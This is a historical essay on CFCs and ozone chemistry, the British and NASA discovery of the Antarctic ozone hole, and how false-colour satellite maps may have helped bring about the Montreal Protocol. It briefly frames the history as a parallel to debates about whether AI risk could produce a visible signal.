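# Antarctic ozone hole images, the Montreal Protocol and the search for a visible signal of AI risk

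## CFCs, the ozone layer and the rules in place by early 1985

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty that governments signed in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer. It set binding limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable industrial chemicals then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, and on halons, related bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Later revisions turned the limits into a phase-out. A little over two years before the signing, a British team had reported a large springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. People soon called it the ozone hole, and NASA turned satellite data on it into widely published coloured maps.

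Scientists had not settled the cause of that loss when the governments signed. Historians and participants still disagree about how much the maps contributed and how much credit belongs to a decade of earlier theory, to diplomacy, or to the low cost of substitutes. A similar dispute exists today over artificial intelligence (AI), where people argue about whether the dangers some researchers predict have a signal that outsiders could recognise, and whether such a signal would lead governments to an agreement. Any judgement on the ozone maps has to start from what governments knew and had already done before the maps existed.

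### Ozone and the Dobson unit

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two (O₂). The American chemist Rowland (1995), in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, put it at about 3 in every 10 million molecules of the atmosphere, with some 90 per cent of it between 10 and 50 km up. Ultraviolet sunlight at wavelengths below 242 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) splits O₂ into single oxygen atoms, and a free atom that joins an O₂ molecule makes ozone. Ozone also absorbs ultraviolet light, which breaks it up again. Formation and breakup roughly balance, so the ozone layer contains a small amount of ozone that is constantly renewed.

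O₂ and O₃ absorb all sunlight below 290 nm before it reaches the ground. Part of the next band, UV-B (290 to 320 nm), gets through, and how much depends on the ozone overhead. UV-B can damage DNA and the immune system and cause cancer, as Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005).

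Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units (DU). One hundred DU is the amount that would form a layer 1 mm thick at sea-level pressure and 0 °C. The global average is about 300 DU, or 3 mm. The unit is named after G. M. B. Dobson, who in the 1920s designed a ground instrument that compares sunlight at two wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one of them (311.45 nm, in a typical pair) moderately and hardly absorbs the other (332.4 nm), so the ratio of their intensities gives the amount of ozone the light has passed through. Stations with these instruments built up the long record needed to show any loss of ozone.

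### How a stable gas reaches the stratosphere

Chemists created CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were flammable or noxious. By the mid-1970s, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's policy brief *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, manufacturers relied on them as coolants, spray-can propellants, solvents for cleaning electronic parts and gas for expanding foam. CFCs were cheap, nonflammable, noncorrosive and nontoxic. Spray cans took the largest share. Rowland and Molina, the two chemists who first raised the alarm, recalled in their joint lecture *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001) that about two-thirds of American CFCs went into aerosols, at a time when the United States used about half of the world's total.

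CFCs were useful because they are chemically inert, and their inertness also lets them reach the stratosphere. Most gases that people release near the ground disappear in one of three ways. Coloured gases absorb visible light and break apart, soluble gases dissolve in rain, and almost all compounds with carbon-hydrogen bonds oxidise. The main CFCs, CCl₃F and CCl₂F₂, are transparent, do not dissolve in rain and contain no hydrogen, so they stay in the air and mix around the globe until they drift above most of the oxygen and ozone, at roughly 25 to 30 km. There, ultraviolet light with wavelengths below 220 nm breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms.

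Very few CFC molecules are that high at any moment, so the average one lasts for decades. In the mid-1970s Rowland and Mario Molina calculated lifetimes of 40 to 75 years for CCl₃F and 75 to 150 years for CCl₂F₂. Twenty years later, a comparison of how much industry had released with how much was still in the air gave 50 and 102 years, within the calculated ranges. This was evidence against an objection critics could always raise, that some undiscovered process nearer the ground was removing the gas.

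What the chlorine does next takes two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and forms chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide loses its oxygen atom to a free oxygen atom that might otherwise have formed new ozone. Together, the reactions turn O₃ and O into two molecules of O₂. The chlorine atom is a catalyst because it emerges unchanged and can repeat the cycle.

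A chlorine atom stops destroying ozone when it reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl), which does not destroy ozone. At 30 km, however, the atom is about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, and other reactive molecules can later free the chlorine from HCl. The chlorine stops for good only when it sinks to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. By then, according to Rowland's figure, each atom has destroyed about 100,000 ozone molecules, so a few parts per billion of chlorine could affect a gas present in parts per million. Industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

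### The warning of 1974 and its reception

Two pairs of scientists independently worked out how chlorine destroys ozone. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, at the University of Michigan, began by asking what would happen in the stratosphere to the hydrogen chloride from the exhaust of NASA's planned space shuttle. They also considered volcanoes. By 1973 they had identified the catalytic chain, though Benedick notes that scientists then believed the stratosphere held very little free chlorine.

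At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in January 1972, Rowland heard that James Lovelock, an independent British scientist with an extremely sensitive detector, had found CCl₃F in the air of both hemispheres, in quantities roughly equal to everything industry had ever made. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992), a study of the scientists' influence on ozone policy, records that Lovelock thought the gas was harmless. Other groups had also looked into the question and found nothing to worry about. Rowland wanted to know where the molecule would end up, and in 1973 he offered the problem to Molina, a new postdoctoral researcher in his group at Irvine, California. Molina ruled out the usual removal routes one by one. The two men then followed the chlorine and found the chain that destroys ozone, unaware that Stolarski and Cicerone had found it some months earlier. Their own contribution was to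 trace the chlorine to a product sold in every supermarket.

Molina and Rowland published in *Nature* in June 1974 and expected a big reaction, but there was hardly any. Molina later found this unsurprising, since the paper concerned "this invisible gas rising in the atmosphere to affect an invisible layer", which protected people from invisible rays. The paper also described a delay that matters for any plan to wait for evidence. Because CFCs take years to climb to 25 km, any observed effect on ozone would keep growing for some time, even after a cut in emissions.

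The story reached the public in September 1974, when Molina and Rowland spoke at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and called on industry to stop releasing CFCs into the air. They also held a press conference with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that the pair told the press conference a 10 per cent loss of ozone could mean as many as 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Newspaper coverage focused on spray cans. Molina recalled that the average American home had 30 or 40 of them. When Rowland's wife threw out the 15 in their house, he remembered thinking "15 down and 6 billion to go", because the world produced six billion a year.

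In 1972 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had already invited its competitors to a meeting on the ecology of fluorocarbons. As a result, 19 companies formed a research panel that eventually paid for at least $20 million of work at universities and government laboratories. The industry became more hostile after the call for a ban. By its own estimate, business worth $200 billion depended on CFCs. Andersen and colleagues describe full-page advertisements that cast doubt on the science, efforts behind the scenes to discourage federal funding, and a suggestion in the trade paper *Aerosol Age* that Rowland and Molina were Soviet KGB agents. Their account is hardly neutral, since one of them ran the treaty's secretariat, but they do not present business as united, and some companies broke with the rest of the industry early.

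In 1975 two research groups tested Rowland and Molina's 1974 calculations by using high-altitude balloons to collect air from the stratosphere. The amounts of the CFC CCl₃F at each height closely matched the calculated profile, which showed that CFCs reached the stratosphere and that sunlight broke them up at the predicted altitudes. The measurements did not show that any ozone had been lost. The same year, a federal committee concluded that regulation would probably be necessary unless the National Academy of Sciences, which was preparing its own study, found a flaw in the theory.

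Rowland and Molina nearly found a flaw in their own theory. They had assumed that chlorine nitrate, a compound of chlorine monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, would be too rare to matter. When they made some and tested it, they found it would last long enough to build up in the stratosphere, where it would hold chlorine in a form that does not attack ozone. The Academy had a report nearly ready for April 1976 and had to delay it for about six months while modellers redid their calculations. Two volumes appeared that September, and Rowland summarised them as one saying "yes" and the other "but". The "yes" mattered a good deal to him because a national body now supported the chemistry, whereas previously he, Molina and Cicerone had been the ones testifying to Congress and state legislatures.

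### Forecasts that would not hold still

Once the chemistry was accepted, the debate turned to how much ozone would be lost, and scientists' estimates kept changing. Rowland and Molina at first expected a decline of 7 to 13 per cent over a century, according to *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in the American opinion magazine Reason. In 1976 the Academy estimated an eventual loss of 7.5 per cent. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that the Academy's next panel, in 1979, raised this to 16.5 per cent if the world went on using CFCs and similar compounds, with half of the loss to come within 30 years. It also reports the view, from a British government study, that such estimates were of doubtful significance. The Academy's estimate then fell to 5 to 9 per cent in March 1982 and to 2 to 4 per cent in February 1984.

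Chlorine was still just as destructive to ozone, but the models had changed. The early ones varied only the amount of CFCs and held the rest of the atmosphere constant. Later ones added the rise in carbon dioxide and methane, and their results differed more widely as they grew more complicated. Under some assumptions about future emissions of these other gases, some runs allowed ozone to increase in the lower atmosphere. Rowland and Molina point to the titles of the Academy's reports, which referred to ozone "reduction" in 1982 and "changes" in 1984.

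The complexity of the chemistry helps to explain the swings. Haas counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light in the stratosphere. Most models included about 150 of these or fewer. The results also depended heavily on economic assumptions. Projected harm to public health was 90 per cent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. The first calculations covered only reactions between gases, because nobody knew what chlorine compounds might do on the surface of particles. That omission later proved important over Antarctica.

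All of the Academy's central estimates were of ozone loss, but their size varied widely. By 1984 the best available estimate had fallen sharply in five years, after rising just as sharply before that, so a minister had an argument for waiting until the next one.

### Spray cans, and then Vienna

American regulators had acted well before this, while the estimates were still high. Oregon and the cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor acted first against CFC aerosols. SC Johnson, and later other firms, sold CFC-free sprays and advertised against their competitors. Federal agencies announced warning labels in the autumn of 1976, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential aerosols. By then, Andersen and colleagues say, almost every American company had switched. Canada, Sweden and Norway also introduced limits, but the rest of Europe largely did not.

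The American ban came seven years before the discovery of the ozone hole, although the IISD brief lists it among the national measures that followed. The ban rested on theory, laboratory work and a few balloon flights, and no one had measured a loss of ozone anywhere. The US government therefore restricted a profitable product without any visible signal.

The aerosol ban may be a limited precedent, because sprays were the use of CFCs that people could most easily give up or replace. A pump, a roll-on stick or a hydrocarbon propellant did the same job, and the alternatives cost so much less that Mexico's aerosol industry switched on its own initiative. The ban did not cover refrigeration, air conditioning, foams and solvents, which had no equally simple substitutes, and worldwide production, after a dip, was rising again by the early 1980s. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric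 ozone depletion*, an article in the *Natural Resources Journal*, describes the aerosol can as the form in which ozone depletion became a major political issue in the mid-1970s. The can had drawn the press to the story, and press interest faded once American sprays no longer contained CFCs. Scientists kept meeting and publishing, but Rowland recalled that regulation barely changed.

The limited international progress came through the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which adopted a plan for research and monitoring in 1977 and decided in 1981 to have a general treaty drafted. Two camps emerged during the drafting. The Toronto group, named after an informal meeting hosted by Canada, wanted international controls on CFCs and put forward a proposal in 1984. Its members included Canada, the United States and the Nordic countries, which were broadly asking others to adopt controls like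 their own. The European Community was the main opponent, joined by Japan and the Soviet Union. Benedick, writing mainly about the later negotiations that he led, says that these governments called the alternatives nonexistent, too costly or unfeasible, and that the Community relied largely on data from a few producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem. The Community had adopted its own decisions on CFCs in 1980 and 1982. But the claim about alternatives was weak at least for aerosols, since the European sprays sold in the United States after 1978 contained no CFCs.

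The two sides could not agree on controls, so the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted in March 1985, sets no limits on the production or use of any substance. It commits its parties to cooperate in research, in observing the atmosphere and in exchanging information, and to adopt policies on human activities that might modify the ozone layer. CFCs appear only in an annex, in a list of many substances thought capable of altering the ozone layer. Many who had wanted controls were disappointed, but the convention did provide the framework for a later protocol that would contain binding limits.

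The governments that held out had some evidence for their position. Benedick concedes that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and that at existing emissions the models did not predict a global loss for at least another twenty years. The available ground-level readings of UV-B showed a decrease. Rowland agrees that the statistical studies available in 1985 seemed to show no significant ozone loss in the northern hemisphere. A winter decline began to appear only from 1986, when he and Neil Harris sorted the long Swiss series from Arosa by month instead of treating it as one set.

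## How the ozone hole was found and turned into a picture

In May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that they had measured a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, where nobody had expected one. Models of the time predicted that ozone would fall first at an altitude of about 40 km, where there is little of it. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that scientists expected the global average of total ozone overhead to fall by only about 1 per cent a decade. Because natural variation is much larger, they thought it would take a decade or more to detect the change. Both men worked on NASA's satellite ozone data, and their account is partly a defence of their own team.

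### A long record from one station

Observers at Halley Bay, a British Antarctic station, had measured the ozone overhead with a Dobson instrument since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of research on the Earth. In *A visual history of the ozone hole*, the historian Grevsmühl (2017) attributes much of the later trust in these measurements to their continuity. The instrument hardly changed, and the team calibrated it regularly and left no significant gaps in the record, so scientists could compare a reading from 1984 with one from 1957.

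The readings were slow to reach Cambridge, where they were analysed. Full records came by ship, usually more than a year after the observations, and until then the stations could send only short messages by radio telex. Jonathan Shanklin, who worked on the data, described this in a comment under *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), climate scientist Gavin Schmidt's reconstruction of the episode. Another commenter, who knows Shanklin, points to a video in which Shanklin traces the investigation to a public open day and to worries about exhaust from the Concorde airliner. Apparently no one had graphed the readings over the long term. Shanklin plotted the lowest springtime values for the whole period, which convinced his superior, Joseph Farman, that something was happening.

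*On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, describes a smooth decline in ozone at Halley that began in about 1975, occurred only in spring, and reached roughly 30 per cent below the earlier level. In October 1983 the station's values dropped below 200 DU for the first time. According to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by the British research funding body UKRI, Shanklin at first thought the decline was peculiar to Antarctica and "only of scientific interest".

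On 10 October 1983 he wrote to Harry Bloxom at NASA's Wallops Island centre in Virginia, reported values of around 200 DU, and asked whether satellite data could confirm them. He also wondered whether the April 1982 eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón had something to do with them. The head of the balloon projects branch replied in late November that he had passed the letter to a colleague, Alfred Holland. Wallops measured ozone from balloons and rockets, while another NASA centre, Goddard in Maryland, ran the satellite instruments. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that Holland contacted anyone at Goddard.

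Shanklin remembers the exchange a little differently. He says these letters went to a group flying balloons from another British station, and that he had separately asked NASA's satellite office about the low readings. "Fortunately there was no reply," he wrote, presumably meaning that a reply might have cost the British credit for finding the hole first. Either way, Goddard could not have answered in 1983 because it had not yet processed that spring's data.

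### The readings NASA flagged

NASA launched the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) on its Nimbus-7 satellite in October 1978, along with a companion instrument called SBUV. Both measured the ultraviolet sunlight that the atmosphere scattered back up to the satellite. TOMS mapped the total ozone above the ground, and SBUV also estimated how much lay at each height.

Contaminants settled on the optical surfaces of both instruments within a year of launch, and an international panel judged the instruments unfit to track the small changes that the models predicted. The team did not find a correction until about 1983. Computers were slow and there were no digital links for the data, so processing ran nearly nine months behind. Bhartia and McPeters say the October 1983 readings were processed in June 1984, but Schmidt says that work began in August.

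The software calculated ozone from the light that reached the satellite. Many different vertical arrangements of ozone can send back almost the same light, so a calculation that starts from the light alone is unstable. The program therefore compared the measured light with 21 standard ozone profiles, which researchers had built largely from balloon and ground measurements, and worked out the total from the ones that fitted. The profiles ran from 200 DU to 650 DU. The program had no reliable profiles for readings far outside that range, so it marked them as suspect. Schmidt gives the cut-off for the mark as 180 DU, which is compatible with a lowest profile of 200 DU.

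The program marked many readings over Antarctica in September and October 1983. Farman later put the share for October at about 70 per cent. The processing team first looked for a fault in the instrument, which had already outlasted its one-year design life several times over. They soon ruled that out because the same instrument was giving normal values everywhere else in the world.

They then compared the satellite's readings with ground measurements from the American station at the South Pole, which the team had long trusted. The data centre that published ozone readings from around the world gave about 300 DU for the station in October 1983, a normal value and roughly double the satellite's. The South Pole figures were wrong because someone there had read the wrong channels on the Dobson instrument, but at the time they made the satellite look wrong. The station's scientists withdrew the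 data in 1986.

Two other stations had correct readings, but neither set helped NASA in the summer of 1984. The British did not send Halley's data to the centre. Shigeru Chubachi measured very low ozone in 1982 at Syowa, the Japanese station, and presented the result at a conference in Greece in 1984, but few people noticed. Martin Heimann, another commenter on Schmidt's post, reports that people at the conference told Chubachi to check his calibration.

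The team had to wait for the next Antarctic spring. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent its new readings directly to Goddard, and this time they matched the satellite data. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August.

### Nature, Prague and the New York Times

The British paper, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985), came out first, in *Nature* in May 1985. Assessments at the time relied on one-dimensional models, which follow the atmosphere up and down but not sideways, for a latitude of 30° N. These models suggested that total ozone would change little for at least another decade, and people often accepted the results by default as estimates for the whole globe. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin wrote that the Antarctic readings showed this approach was inadequate.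 They suspected that chlorine from CFCs had caused the ozone losses and tied the timing of the losses to the extreme cold over Antarctica in early spring, though other explanations remained open.

Accounts of the paper's reception differ. UKRI describes it as a considerable shock to the world. Farman, interviewed for the British Library's oral history of science, remembered almost no response and had the impression that nobody who knew about ozone had read the paper. Grevsmühl finds that scientists reacted promptly but that few news outlets took notice. The shock came later, at least for the general public. Farman said the British team heard very little until the American embassy in London rang to say that Bob Watson of NASA was bringing some satellite maps.

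Pawan Bhartia showed the first of those maps in Prague in August 1985. The map, for 1 October 1983, showed that the loss extended over the whole continent, which the readings from Halley could not show. "No one had any idea of the area that this phenomenon covered," he told Hansen (2012) in *Discovering the ozone hole*, an interview that NASA published for the treaty's twenty-fifth anniversary. The map drew a good deal of attention later that month in Salzburg, at a meeting of ozone scientists that Donald Heath, who led NASA's SBUV team, had begun to organise the year before. According to Bhartia and McPeters, Sherwood Rowland, who was there, borrowed a copy from Heath and gave it to the *New York Times*. In another account, Heath gave the map to the newspaper himself.

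The *Times* printed a map on 7 November 1985 with an article by Walter Sullivan, its science reporter. Schmidt notes that the map was for a slightly different day in October 1983 from the one Bhartia had shown. The article also introduced the public to the word "hole". Schmidt credits Rowland with coining the term some months earlier. Farman remembered that NASA issued a press release, a Washington reporter asked questions, and somebody answered that it looked like a hole. He said the word first appeared in the *Washington Post* and remarked that nobody quite owned up to the phrase. The *Times* article is the earliest printed use that Schmidt and Grevsmühl identify, so Farman probably had the wrong newspaper. It is less certain who said it first, but the word seems to have come from people looking at the satellite maps, whereas the British had written of "large losses".

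### The story of the discarded data

A different version of these events became famous. In Benedick's account, which is close to the usual one, American satellites had failed to signal the trend because their computers were programmed to reject losses of that size as anomalies. Time's *The Heat Is On* said that the computers dismissed any drop of 30 per cent or more, and that NASA found the hole in its records only after the British had reported it. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), a letter in a statisticians' bulletin, recounts a rumour, whose source the writer could not remember, that NASA missed the discovery because it used modern "robust" methods, which limit the influence of extreme values. NASA Earth Observatory's own *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present* also gives the gist, saying that the software set aside readings far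 from the expected ones and that the team overlooked them.

The story is right that the software marked the low values because nobody had supplied a profile for so little ozone, but the rest is mostly wrong. NASA kept the readings, as Farman conceded, though he thought the whole arrangement so mad "you could scream". The team also did not have to wait for the British to tell them. Bhartia and McPeters say that the people managing the data found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They are interested parties, but Schmidt obtained the abstract that the team had submitted for Prague in December 1984, five months before the *Nature* paper.

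Farman's account is harder to match to the dates. He believed that NASA knew of the loss by about January 1985 and took until October to rework the data and draw what he called "pretty maps". But Bhartia showed a map in August. Farman may have been thinking of the visit to the embassy, when he first saw a map.

His other complaint is stronger. He said the software flagged most of the October readings, but nobody had written code to report how many. Bhartia and McPeters's timetable implies that somebody noticed anyway, soon after the data were processed. They blame the next few months' delay on a lack of reliable ground measurements for comparison. Schmidt attributes the whole affair to poor communication between separate groups, which seems the better explanation. In the summer of 1984 the British had a long ground record that showed the loss, NASA had satellite data that showed its extent,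 and the one station the two sides might have checked against was reporting wrong values.

NASA's range of profiles was still too narrow. It reflected the team's idea of what ozone could do, and the atmosphere had gone outside it. There had been some warning, because an earlier NASA instrument, in orbit from 1970, had occasionally recorded lower ozone over Antarctica than anywhere else in the world, though no one could tell whether those values were real. Bhartia told Hansen that the 1981 data contained hints of the hole itself. But the case is a poor example of a computer keeping scientists from a discovery. Schmidt thinks NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would have reported the loss soon enough if Farman had not published.

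### From 140,000 readings to one map

Before drawing a map, the team had to get usable numbers for the places where the software had failed. They made new ozone profiles by extrapolating linearly from the old ones. For example, subtracting the difference between the 250 DU and 200 DU profiles at each height from the 200 DU profile gives a profile for 150 DU. Balloon measurements later showed that the real profiles had a different shape in the lower stratosphere. Bhartia and McPeters compared the 1985 map with a recent one for the same date, made with correct profiles, and found that the 1985 values were somewhat off but the pattern was much the same.

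Grevsmühl estimates that each map combined about 140,000 readings from a single day, which would have been unreadable as printed numbers. The team chose a few levels of ozone and drew a contour line through all the places that shared each level, as a hill map does for height. Meteorologists had long drawn their data this way, and *The Creation of Global Imaginaries*, an earlier essay by Grevsmühl, places the ozone maps in that tradition. The team then filled each band between two lines with a single colour. The levels were far enough apart that the map needed only a handful of colours, and viewers could take it in at a glance.

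Printers call this false colour because the colours represent ranges of a measured quantity, not how the sky looks. On the early maps, light blue stood for high ozone, and yellow and red for the most severe loss. NASA's current maps nearly reverse this, with red and pink for high ozone and blue and purple for loss. Either scheme fits the data, but red in the middle of a blue disc is much more alarming, and that is how people first saw the hole in colour.

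NASA also chose to map the southern hemisphere from above the South Pole. This made the hemisphere a disc with Antarctica at its centre, so the lowest ozone values appeared where the eye naturally goes. A rectangular world map would have stretched Antarctica along the bottom edge, where few readers look. Grevsmühl adds that the later, more globe-like versions resembled the photograph of the whole Earth that Apollo 17 astronauts took in 1972, which readers already knew.

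Because these maps divide a smooth quantity into coloured bands, two places that differ by one Dobson unit can fall in different colours, while two that differ by 20 can share one. The edge of the hole therefore depends partly on where the mapmaker placed a contour line. The edge also moves, and maps for 1 and 3 October 1983 show the low-ozone region rotating and spreading until it touched the tip of South America.

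More seriously, a single map cannot show a loss, because it records only one day and readers cannot tell whether Antarctica always looks like that in October. NASA therefore printed maps in series, with the same outline and colours, so that only the ozone changed. Edward Tufte, who writes on statistical graphics, calls such sets small multiples. One pair that Bhartia presented in Prague showed 3 October in 1979 and 1983. Ozone had fallen steeply over Antarctica, but there was no visible difference at lower latitudes. Television later broadcast animations made by putting such maps one after another on film.

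One of the two British graphs plotted the October ozone average at Halley for every year from 1957 to 1984, and below it the February average, which had not dropped in the same way. For the other, Farman invented what he called a new method of presentation. Thin lines marked the average and extremes recorded at Halley between 1957 and 1973, forming an "envelope" for comparison with later readings. The recent October readings lay well below it. Any reader who understood the envelope could see that these values were unprecedented, which Farman wanted to be obvious without any talk of frequency distributions.

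The British graphs were no more neutral than NASA's maps. The published version compressed the time axis of an early draft by Shanklin, which made the decline look steeper. The British also plotted rising concentrations of two CFCs on the same graph, with the scale inverted so that the CFC marks fell along with the ozone. Grevsmühl calls the link between CFCs and ozone loss reasonable for its time but speculative over Antarctica, and the matching curves could not prove it. Still, the British graph suggested a cause, while NASA's maps showed neither CFCs nor the countries that made them.

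Farman expected the graphs to reach lay people, but there is little sign that they did. Grevsmühl suggests this was partly because they showed a single place, while the maps showed half the planet. That is plausible, but the graphs and the map were also published differently. The graphs appeared in a four-page letter in a scientific journal, while the map reached a newspaper through either one of the best-known scientists in the field or a senior man at NASA. If Rowland had given Sullivan the Halley graph in November, the newspaper might have printed it too, though probably without the word "hole".

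### What 0.19 cm means

The *Times* printed in black and white, so its map ran from white, for high ozone, to a black patch over Antarctica. The legend gave the ozone overhead as a thickness in centimetres, and black meant less than 0.19 cm. In Dobson units:

0.19 cm = 1.9 mm = 190 DU

The air at the edge of the black patch still held about 63 per cent of the global average of 300 DU, and there was less ozone further in. Satellite readings for the South Pole that October were about half of the mistaken figure of 300 DU, or near 150 DU (0.15 cm). So the region that looked empty on the page still held roughly half or more of the global average.

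The legend's conversion to millimetres is accurate and makes the amount of ozone easy to picture, but it also makes the whole ozone layer seem flimsy. Ozone is spread thinly through tens of kilometres of air and doesn't form a layer 2 or 3 mm thick anywhere. A reader who learns that 1.9 mm was left over Antarctica also needs to know that 3 mm is normal to judge how bad this was.

"Hole" also suggests something permanent, when the loss lasts about two months each year. Looking back in 2012, Bhartia thought people had been frightened by something that happened mostly where few people live. But the word conveyed scientists' surprise much better than "thinning", which might have been more accurate. They had expected a global loss of about 1 per cent a decade, and about a third of the ozone over part of the planet was now vanishing every spring.

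The full satellite measurements appeared in *Nature* in August 1986, in a paper by Stolarski, co-discoverer of the chlorine chain, and five colleagues at NASA. They had reprocessed the data with proper low-ozone profiles in the program, and their values for October 1983 matched those from Halley. They found that ozone falls during September, as the Sun returns, and reaches its lowest point in mid-October. Between 1979 and 1985 the October average at the centre of the hole fell by 40 per cent, and the highest value in the surrounding ring of ozone-rich air fell by 20 per cent.

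The newspaper map did not show that the ring had lost a fifth of its peak ozone in six years. It showed the ring in the pale shades used for high ozone, because the ring still had far more than the centre. The ring's loss also suggests that winds had not merely pushed the ozone outwards from the Pole, since the ring should then have gained what the centre lost.

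## The case that the pictures helped make the treaty

Pawan Bhartia, who showed the first satellite map in Prague, thinks it led almost directly to the treaty. He told Hansen that people only had to look at a picture "to physically see atmospheric chemistry", and that policymakers did not need much persuading. He was recalling his own team's work 25 years later, and his account is too simple. The talks lasted until September 1987, several governments entered them opposed to controls, and the negotiators maintained that they had deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions. Anyone who thinks the pictures mattered has to explain how they could influence people who had agreed to ignore the hole.

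*Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (2023), an article in the *British Journal for the History of Science*, makes this case most fully. It covers the period from the announcement of the ozone hole's discovery in May 1985 to the signing of the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The article accepts that other things helped, such as American industry's head start on substitutes and the United States' desire for other countries to adopt limits like its own. But it argues that earlier scholars concentrated on interests, experts and arguments and paid little attention to pictures. According to the article, NASA's maps and films appeared in all the important settings, including scientific reports, Senate hearings, television and talks to diplomats, and made it increasingly hard to argue against limits on CFCs.

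### Litfin's "sense of crisis"

The article borrows a central idea from the political scientist Karen Litfin, author of *Ozone Discourses* (1994). Haas had attributed the treaty to an "epistemic community", a network of scientists and officials who trusted the science and wanted an early agreement. Litfin thought this explanation was incomplete. According to India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of her book, she held that competing bodies of knowledge were the critical factor in the negotiations, and that much depended on how people framed and interpreted them. She gave a large role to "knowledge brokers", who bridge the gap between scientists and officials.

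Litfin wrote that the ozone hole created "a sense of crisis", although her book is also one of the sources for the official decision to set it aside. The two claims are compatible. Before 1985, a government that opposed limits could reply that nobody had measured a loss of ozone anywhere and that, according to the models, there were decades to consider the problem. By 1986 there was a large loss that no model had predicted. Delegates could find the earlier reply less convincing without mentioning Antarctica or agreeing about the cause.

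The sociologist Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, similarly calls the discovery an alarm signal that completely changed how people saw the problem. His example is DuPont, which promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. In 1986 the company signalled that it would no longer oppose international controls, and Grundmann believes the ozone hole was the evidence that convinced it. If he is right, the discovery changed DuPont's position, but the maps may not have played a part. Much of the evidence has the same problem, because the maps came out within months of the British paper and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

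### From one station to the whole planet

Historians argue first that the maps let people see a loss they could not otherwise have noticed. Ozone depletion had been a forecast for eleven years. Rowland told the *New York Times* in December 1986 that the Antarctic loss had changed it "from being a computer hypothesis plausible for the future to a current reality". The Halley graph showed the same loss only to readers who could interpret it, whereas on a map it was a patch of a different colour. Grundmann thinks the word "hole" contributed too. Since the mid-1970s people had talked about a "thinning" of the ozone layer, which suggests worn cloth, whereas a hole suggests a punctured balloon.

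The maps also made the problem look much larger. Grevsmühl has studied how images help turn highly local events into global issues, with the ozone hole as his main case. The effect came partly from the satellite's wider coverage and partly from NASA's design, a series of matching half-globe maps. A viewer who compares one October with the next sees the patch deepen and can easily imagine the following year's map. Kenneth Walker, a scholar of rhetoric, argues that these series made it legitimate to speculate about a risk to the whole planet. It was speculation because the early maps did not show the loss spreading to the latitudes where most people live. The case for a global danger rested on the theory about CFCs, which was older than the maps and did not depend on them.

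The treaty's official rationale became the precautionary principle, the view that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious danger. Americans had used the principle before. Grundmann points out that the Clean Air Act of 1977 required only "a reasonable expectation" of harm, not conclusive proof. Ralph Cicerone had also told Congress that if the models were wrong by a factor of two, the problem could be half as big or twice as big. But while the uncertainty was only a range of numbers in a report, opponents of regulation could dwell on the lower end.

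The ozone hole was worse than scientists had forecast, and it gave governments a reason for caution whatever its cause. If CFCs were responsible, the models had badly underestimated their effect. If they were not, scientists understood the stratosphere less well than they had thought, and nobody could put much trust in the estimates that made waiting look safe. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* similarly argues that the pictures helped win people over to precaution, either because of the hole itself or because of the uncertainty it had revealed. Nobody had reliable figures for the risk from the hole, so negotiators had to rely on the precautionary principle, which did not need them. One American scientist, who had for a time argued against a human cause for the hole, told Grundmann in 1995 that he had always favoured prudent action. He compared it to buying fire insurance, which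 people do without predicting a fire.

Industrialists and sceptics used the uncertainty about what was causing the ozone loss as a reason to wait. The historians think the pictures made a difference here, because journalists who had seen the maps took the threat as a fact and treated the scientists' failure to explain it as one more reason to act. In October 1986, for example, a French newsreader reported that Susan Solomon, one of the American scientists investigating the hole, was very worried that science could not explain its growth.

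### Watson and his maps

Much of the direct evidence concerns Robert Watson, a British chemist who worked for NASA and chaired the international assessment of ozone science. He could see the latest results from Donald Heath's satellite group well before scientists outside NASA did, and the historians regard him as a knowledge broker in Litfin's sense.

In October 1985, the American embassy in London invited Joseph Farman to meet Watson and look at the newest maps. This was the first official response to Farman's paper in *Nature*, published five months earlier. Adrian Tuck of the UK Meteorological Office also came and complimented Farman on his team's findings, which Tuck thought the maps clearly confirmed. Farman remembered that things moved much faster after this meeting. But the maps also independently confirmed the British readings, and that confirmation would have impressed scientists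 in any format.

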